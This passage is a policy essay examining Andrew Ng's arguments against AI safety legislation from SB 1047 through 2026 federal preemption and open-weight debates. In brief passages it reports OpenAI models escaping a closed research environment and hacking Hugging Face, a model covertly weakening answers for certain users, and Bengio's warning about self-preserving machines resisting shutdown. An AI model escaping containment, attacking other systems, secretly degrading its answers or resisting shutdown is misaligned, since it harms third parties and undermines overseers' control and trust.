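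Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had testified to the US Senate alongside Sam Altman, answered Ng within a day or so in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, accusing him of leaving society to pay for half a billion dollars of damage. This is a serious problem for Ng's position, because a criminal who misuses a model can rarely pay $500 million, and if the developer doesn't pay either, the victims or taxpayers must. Marcus compared AI with explosives, which have many good uses but whose manufacturers must follow rules about production and sale. Whether a model is more like a motor or dynamite depends on what it can do, which the bill would have required developers to find out. Marcus was unfair to say that Ng seemed to want an "absolute free pass" for AI, since Ng had proposed rules for applications and compulsory transparency for large platforms. But Marcus also asked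 which of the bill's requirements would stifle anyone, and Ng had not explained this in his June letter.

### The July letter and the August amendments

Ng was more specific in July, in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024). He had read the draft carefully and found it "ambiguous and very hard to follow". Wiener amended the bill in August, and Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes on behalf of the Action Fund. They dealt with a good part of Ng's letter:

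| Ng's objection in July | The final text |
|---|---|
| Developers must certify compliance under penalty of perjury, though even leading researchers are unsure what harms models might cause | A signed statement, with no new criminal liability |
| A jury may decide years later that a developer's safeguards were not "reasonable" | Still possible, but "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard, replaces "reasonable assurance" |
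| A new Frontier Model Division with a five-person board could dictate standards, charge fees and attract lobbyists | No division; an existing agency makes the rules and a nine-member board approves them |
| The division could change the fine-tuning threshold until small teams needed auditors | A $10 million floor that no agency can lower |
| Developers must protect altered copies from misuse, though experts disagree on how | Kept, for copies that the developer controls |

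Ng's worry about small teams was sound when he wrote it, because the July bill set no minimum spending threshold for fine-tuning. The threat of prison was weaker than it sounded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that perjury in California requires stating as true something you know to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. Ng came close to saying this when he suggested that developers could rely on expert advice to show they did not intend to lie. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator was less careful, and promoted the idea that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse.

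In discussing altered copies, Ng quoted the bill's duty to protect "the covered model and all covered model derivatives", followed by an ellipsis. The next words, in both the committee's June text and the final bill, are "controlled by the developer", so this duty doesn't extend to copies that strangers have downloaded. Other clauses did cover those copies by requiring developers to take reasonable care that altered copies did not cause critical harm, so Ng could have made much of his case without the cut.

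The hindsight problem was arguably worse for open models than Ng noticed. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how its safety protocol compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. If most of them kept their weights private, a company that published its own might look careless.

### The TIME essay

The day after the Assembly passed the bill, Ng made his last appeal against it in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). He accepted that some amendments, including the removal of criminal perjury and the dollar thresholds, had made it "less bad". He still objected mainly that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology. He also thought that companies would need "armies of lawyers" to interpret it, and that higher compliance costs would discourage the release of open models.

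Ng argued that fewer open models would make AI less safe, because academics use them to spot problems and propose solutions. This is a good argument against any rule that would end open releases, but SB 1047 put no duties on models below its thresholds, so researchers would have kept the ones they already had. They risked losing access to the next generation if its developers decided not to publish the weights. Ng wanted California to invest in research instead. He did not mention that the bill included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to widen access for researchers and start-ups, although lawmakers would still have had to fund it.

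### A start-up with $2 million

Suppose a start-up spends $2 million adapting an open-weight model to answer questions about tax law. If the original model is below the threshold, as every model apparently was in June 2024, the bill doesn't apply to anybody involved.

Now suppose that the original is a covered model that cost $150 million to train. At $2 an hour per chip, $2 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The start-up has spent a fifth of the $10 million threshold and used about a twentieth of the 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It is not a "developer" under the bill, so it needs no safety protocol, auditor or signed statement. (The final text seems to contain a slip here. It defines a fine-tuned "derivative" as one that cost *more* than $10 million to fine-tune, so the start-up's model is apparently neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. Ng was right that the drafting was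 hard to follow.)

The start-up still depends on a developer releasing the original model for free. The bill voided any contract term, including one in a licence, that shifted the developer's liability to users in return for access. Brookings accepts that a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions, given that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

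If the developer thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay for a $500 million disaster, the expected cost is $500,000, which is small compared with a $150 million training run. If the chance is 1 in 10, the expected cost is $50 million, and a company that earns nothing directly from the model might offer it only as a paid service. The start-up would then have to rent access or use an older open model. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, predicted that the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models in this way.

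The indirect harm Ng feared was possible, but its size would have depended on how dangerous a developer believed its model to be. A developer who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 should probably keep the weights private anyway. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, as Brookings notes, so SB 1047 would have caused only part of any decline in open releases.

### Scientists and investors

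Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it the "bare minimum". They pointed out that it had no licensing regime and that companies would assess their own risks without needing permission to train or release a model. In 2023 Ng had mainly opposed licensing, so much of what he said then did not apply to the bill. Large developers had also already promised to voluntarily take many of the measures it required.

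The four professors responded to the charge that the risks were science fiction by saying that if so, companies should have no issue with being accountable for them. This argument works for liability, because nobody has to pay for a disaster that doesn't happen, but it works less well for audits and paperwork, which cost money whether or not the danger is real.

Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, arguing that its shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because developers can't switch off a model that others have downloaded. The bill's wording gave some support to this argument until August, when Wiener made clear that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control. Li also said that "budding coders" would have to predict every possible use of their models. This was wrong, because hardly any of them could spend the $10 million on computation needed to fall under the bill.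 Bengio (2024) replied to her in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that the bill was a "light touch and measured first step".

Yann LeCun, Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Wiener wrote to both firms on 1 July, complaining of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". Andreessen Horowitz later claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of training costs, which Brookings attributes to a misreading of the definition of "developer". Some critics were more interested in repairing the bill. In August, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, three organisations that support open AI, sent Wiener a letter about its benefits and risks.

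### Did the big companies want it?

In the TIME essay, Ng repeated his charge of regulatory capture. He wrote that some sellers of proprietary models would hate to compete with free software and "have lobbied intensely for regulations to kneecap it". He named no company and did not explicitly say that they had lobbied for this bill. But if his theory is right, the companies with the most to lose from open models would probably have supported SB 1047.

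Most sellers of closed models did not support the bill. OpenAI, the best known of them, raised concerns about innovation and argued that regulation was best left to the federal government (Friedland, 2024, *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047*). Google and Meta also opposed the bill, though Ng's theory would predict Meta's opposition because it released its models openly. Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position but would prefer federal legislation.

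Anthropic's position comes closest to supporting Ng's account. In July it said it could not back the bill without amendments, and in August, after Wiener had made some, it concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. But Anthropic had also asked that the state be allowed to sue only after harm had occurred or when it was imminent, a change that Brookings thinks significantly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. A company that wanted to use the bill against rivals with open models would have had little reason to ask for weaker enforcement.

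Musk endorsed the bill despite his stake in xAI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, guesses that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety deserves much of the credit.

Fortune (2024) noted that some of the companies and AI leaders opposing the bill had previously called for regulation. Marcus had made a similar point in June, saying that companies ask for rules in front of the Senate and then fight them when they are proposed. The list of opponents fits Marcus's explanation better than Ng's. Ng could reply that the companies were holding out for a federal law they could shape, though this would again make his charge hard to disprove. His narrower claim, that the bill would favour closed models, could be true even if no closed developer wanted the bill.

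### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Two of the reasons Newsom gave in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) are close to Ng's. He objected to a threshold based on cost and computation instead of "actual risks", and he said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley made a similar point in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, where he said such safeguards seemed like overkill for an AI designed to write poetry, although a model costing over $100 million is rarely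 designed only for that purpose.

Elsewhere in his veto message, Newsom disagreed with Ng or ignored his concerns. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. Ng had also said that small models can do harm, but he argued from this that the law should regulate applications, while Newsom's worry could equally justify a law that covers more models. Newsom did not mention open-source software, perjury or vague drafting. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", said that developers must adopt safety protocols, and thought that California might well need to act alone. Wiener protested that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

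Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) on 2 October. He quoted Newsom's criticism that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" and Newsom's praise for evidence-based federal work, but left out the passages in which Newsom accepted the danger and the case for state action. Ng thanked many people, including LeCun, Li, Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan of Y Combinator and the investor Martin Casado, who had organised much of the opposition. Newsom named none of the bill's critics, so his message doesn't show which of them, if any, persuaded him.

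Newsom signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills around the same time. One of them requires watermarks on AI-generated content, which Ng had asked for in July. Newsom also promised to keep working with the Legislature on catastrophic risks, and a year later signed a lighter law for frontier developers, SB 53.

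## Ng on state laws, security rules and open models, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, after Newsom's veto had stopped one state bill, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws nationwide with a provision in President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill". R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the provision would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It relied on federal preemption, the rule that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

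### The failed moratorium

Ng was disappointed that the moratorium on state AI laws did not pass. In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), he argued that lobbyists are most likely to win anti-competitive rules while a technology is new and poorly understood, because companies can then say almost anything about its dangers and journalists tend to repeat it. He thought a moratorium would have given regulators time to learn which risks are realistic. He gave the example of Texas, where legislators learned this as they worked. They started with a bill much like SB 1047 and ended with one about specific applications, which puts more of the burden on government agencies than on companies.

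Texas is an awkward example of the need for a moratorium, because its legislators learned all this without one. The proposed moratorium did not distinguish between technology and applications, so it would apparently also have kept Texas from enforcing much of the law that Ng liked. It would have suspended state rules on AI in hiring or lending along with rules on models. Ng partly conceded the point, writing that ten years might have been "a step too far" and suggesting a moratorium of perhaps two years on only the most problematic proposals.

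Ng was right that ignorance helps lobbyists, but it also helps those who want no rules. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the moratorium on behalf of hundreds of businesses, and OpenAI had proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*.

Ng also warned that companies would struggle to follow a patchwork of state laws. Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025) reports that six state attorneys general had called that fear overstated, arguing that states build on one another's laws. The next two state laws on frontier models were in fact fairly similar.

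### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but drops its outside audits and liability for harm. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the $65 billion annual rate it had reportedly reached by August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

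*California Builds AI Regulatory Regime* (2025), published in The Batch, preferred SB 53 to SB 1047 but complained that SB 53 still burdened models. It argued that disclosure requirements for a model make no sense because nobody knows the model's applications until someone builds them. The premise is true, but it could equally support disclosure. If nobody can foresee the applications, legislators can't write rules for all of them in advance, and facts about what the model can do become more useful. SB 53 also resembles what Ng asked the Senate for in 2023, which was compulsory transparency for the largest companies and lighter duties for small ones. The main difference is that SB 53 applies to model developers.

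Ng attacked New York's RAISE Act in July 2025, while it was awaiting the governor's signature. He wrote that its requirements were "ambiguous and unreasonable" and would hamper open source without making anyone meaningfully safer. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described it as mainly a transparency bill, like SB 53 but more ambitious. The article also found that one industry group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the act in December.

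The companies' positions did not fit the theory of regulatory capture. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI argued for nationwide rules instead. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried that the bill was "a real risk to smaller companies", an unlikely complaint from a company that wanted the law to drive out small rivals.

### One bad law in fifty

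In March 2026 the White House proposed a national AI framework that would override state laws limiting AI development if Congress enacted it. States would keep control over zoning, general consumer protection laws and their own use of AI. Ng supported the framework in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), arguing that a single unproductive state law could stifle AI in all fifty states and perhaps globally.

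Ng's argument is partly right on the arithmetic. If each state had a 2% chance of passing such a law in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 64%. But the same reasoning applies to good laws. When Congress does nothing, one large state can set a useful standard for everyone, and preemption would remove that possibility whether or not Congress put anything in its place.

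Preemption could also make the regulatory capture Ng fears easier, because a company seeking favourable rules can more easily influence one legislature than fifty. During the SB 1047 debate, OpenAI and Microsoft both said they preferred federal legislation. Ng answers that states have fewer resources for understanding AI. That is plausible, but it is a reason to help states hire experts as well as a reason to overrule them.

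### Testing messages on the public

Most of the March letter concerned what Ng called the "anti-AI coalition". He said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction. He objected to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He cited "a large study" by a UK group and thanked the AI Panic blog.

The study was probably by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements. According to Reletter's *AI PANIC*, the blog had covered a study entitled *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab had sought money for experiments on that question. It planned to recruit about 1,600 participants for studies in the United States and Britain, with eight experimental conditions in each. In Ng's summary, warnings of extinction largely failed, while AI-enabled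 warfare and environmental damage resonated better, and job loss and harm to children also motivated people.

Ng took the result as a victory, writing that doomsayers had pushed the extinction argument and "our community beat it back". The study can show that a message doesn't work, but not that Ng's side is the reason. People may find extinction too remote to do anything about, or may never have heard much about it. The study also doesn't measure whether any of the dangers are real, since a message about a real danger can still motivate people less, just as a warning about lung cancer might motivate smokers less than one about bad breath.

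Ng's description of the purpose was fair. In its proposal for $52,750, Social Change Lab promised open publication and a workshop for practitioners. "Propaganda" is a stronger charge. Campaigners who sincerely worry about several things usually lead with the one that people care about, and Ng agreed that warfare, the environment, jobs and children all deserved serious attention. Doing so becomes dishonest if they exaggerate, as Ng thought they did about data centres, or if they hide their real aims.

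Ng was right to expect more of this. That summer, the polling firm Engagious tested messages on American conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a sequence that works with both groups. The sequence starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves on to AI systems escaping their test environments, and ends with catastrophe.

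Ng compared the campaign to the fear of nuclear power, which he said oil companies had spread for years and which had led to millions of deaths from air pollution from other energy sources. He is right that excessive caution can kill people, but the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl surely frightened the public more than any oil company did. If AI is similar, companies that want to avoid heavy regulation have a strong interest in preventing the first serious accident.

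### A "legitimate risk"

Ng's tone changed in June, when the White House issued an executive order on frontier models. Anthropic's model Mythos had proved much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws that attackers can exploit. The order called for stronger defences and set up a framework for companies to share their models with the government voluntarily. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), Ng called the order "a close call" but a reasonable compromise. He wrote that the danger was "a legitimate risk", unlike the science fiction behind earlier proposals.

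Ng argued that better tools for finding flaws will eventually favour defenders, because defenders can fix what they find. Until then, attackers may find flaws that defenders have not had the resources to fix. The argument therefore depends on how quickly people can fix software.

AI can speed up finding flaws more than it speeds up fixing them. Suppose AI tools find 1,000 flaws a month in widely used software and its maintainers can fix 600. Attackers with the same tools would then have 400 more unfixed flaws to choose from each month. Many maintainers are volunteers, and users still have to install each fix. This doesn't refute Ng's long-run claim, since developers may eventually use AI to remove most flaws before release, but it does mean that the length of the transition matters a great deal.

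Ng's support for the sharing did not strictly break his rule that governments should regulate applications and leave models alone, because the sharing was voluntary. But he welcomed it because of what a model could do before anyone had made a product with it. The ability to find software flaws is specific enough to test, unlike the general safety of the electric motors in his analogy, and Ng thought it helpful for the government to look. A voluntary scheme is least effective with developers who have the most to hide, and the remaining disagreement is largely about whether developers may refuse.

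Ng used hair braiding as an example to argue against compulsion. Many US states require hundreds of hours of training for a licence to braid hair commercially, to prevent problems such as lice. He would prefer no regulation to that, and most people would probably agree. But the worst outcome of bad braiding is minor and easy to treat, so the example is weak evidence about cases where a single failure could do serious damage.

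### Fable 5

That same month Ng made two complaints about access to frontier models, the first about Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, some of which limited its use for hacking and bioweapons. Those limits seemed well justified to Ng, but he objected that Anthropic also restricted the use of Fable 5 to develop competing language models, and that at first it secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing such research. After a backlash, Anthropic made the restriction visible but kept it.

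Ng said Anthropic's reason was that it would be unsafe for others to make advances in AI this way, presumably because AI systems could speed up AI research until nobody can keep control. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. But it also notes that Anthropic produced 80% of its own code with its Claude Code tool. Ng's theory would lead one to expect a company to restrict other people's research while continuing its own, and this is probably his best example. However, the restriction was a term of service that no regulator had imposed. OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of its models to build competitors, so the practice doesn't depend on a safety argument.

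Then the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos or Fable, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 for everyone three days after its launch, according to Raj (2026) in *This Week in AI Dev*. Ng thought the government's temporary restriction was inappropriate, but he also thought Anthropic had invited it by using fear to market its products.

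If Anthropic's warnings were a plan to profit from regulation, it backfired badly here. The episode did strengthen Ng's case for open models, because every Fable 5 customer lost access at once, whereas nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Kahn reports that the British government began to study the consequences of losing access to American models. But Ng had just approved of limits on hacking and bioweapons, which users can strip from an open-weight model.

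### The open-weight letter

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to the best American models in July 2026. US officials accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and considered restrictions. On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argued that outside researchers can find flaws in open models and develop safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Willison counted 235 signatories, all companies and organisations rather than individuals, including Amazon, which had appointed Ng to its board in 2024.

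Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

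Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while even the best defence takes years. Ng had argued in 2023 that drug companies would be ahead of terrorists. Amodei proposed testing each model to find out.

Compulsory testing could still favour closed models without banning open ones. A company that finds a problem in a closed model can add a filter and monitor its customers, while the developer of an open model may have to withhold it. In August, Amodei answered the general charge that such rules favour large companies. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size. Sacks predicted long queues of models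 waiting for approval at a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn thought the comparison worked against Sacks, since most people are glad that drivers need licences. He accepted that large restaurant chains comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

The list of signatories weakens the broad version of Ng's claim. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, and by the end of July two of the three companies had publicly defended open weights. But signing a letter takes little commitment, and both companies had hesitated. Fortune (2026) asked whether such support was genuine and noted that, the day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided directly opposing a ban.

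On a podcast on 28 August, Ng still blamed "a handful of leading AI companies" for fearmongering, according to NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客* (2026). The evidence by then, however, pointed mainly to one company.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views, and other insiders added their own warnings. Ng told Bloomberg TV that fears of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng said the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the boom for publicity and to shape regulation, and was doing it again. Her publication had found people imitating one another rather than coordinating.

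People who resign and attack their employer seem unlikely to be part of its publicity campaign, an objection Hinton also made in 2023. The companies did not seem to welcome the attention either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the labs as being "in full panic" about the public's dislike of AI and data centres even before the warnings. Fortune (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents opposed building data centres rapidly. Companies that need those data centres have a good deal to lose from public fear, though some may also gain from it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought the fears were helping the industry sell cybersecurity products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

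Ng's view of what AI researchers in general worry about has more support. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of nearly 4,000 researchers. Most were not preoccupied with an apocalypse, though they may still have thought the risk was real.

Hinton and Bengio are among those who still think the risk of extinction is real. In May, Bengio warned that hyperintelligent machines with their own "preservation goals" could cause human extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). A machine that aims to preserve itself would have a reason to resist people who try to switch it off. One can dispute how likely this is, but the warning is more specific than the "it could happen" that Ng complained about in 2023.

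### Models that left the test environment

On the August podcast, the host asked Ng about Yoshua Bengio's fear that nobody could control AI smarter than people. Ng answered that nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly either, because winds blow it about. Early aeroplanes crashed and killed people, but engineers learned from the crashes and flying became safe. In the same way, he said, developers carefully increase what AI can do in "a controlled environment in which to measure what's wrong".

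This is a better argument than the one about radio waves and aliens, because it is based on how a dangerous technology became safe. It depends on the failures being small enough to learn from, which Bengio doubts. Aviation is also a strange model for someone who opposes regulating technology, because regulators certify a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers and certify its engines separately.

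In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. Some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI said the new controls were also a response to Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack but posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework.

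Under Ng's 2023 definition, a model that engineers are still testing is not yet an application. OpenAI's models were still being tested when they breached another company's security, so on his view there was nothing yet to regulate. The victim can sue the developer under ordinary law, but only after the breach. A rule that applies only to applications gives regulators no reason to inspect the test environment beforehand.

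Ng could fix the rule by treating a test as a use. Governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses without waiting for anyone to sell the virus, and they could also require secure test environments for models with strong hacking abilities. Huang, who shares Ng's view that governments should regulate products rather than AI itself, came close to this position in September. According to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that developers should test AI in sealed laboratories and delay anything unsafe, as they would an aircraft engine. A government that made this compulsory would have to examine the models themselves to decide which are dangerous enough to need a sealed laboratory.
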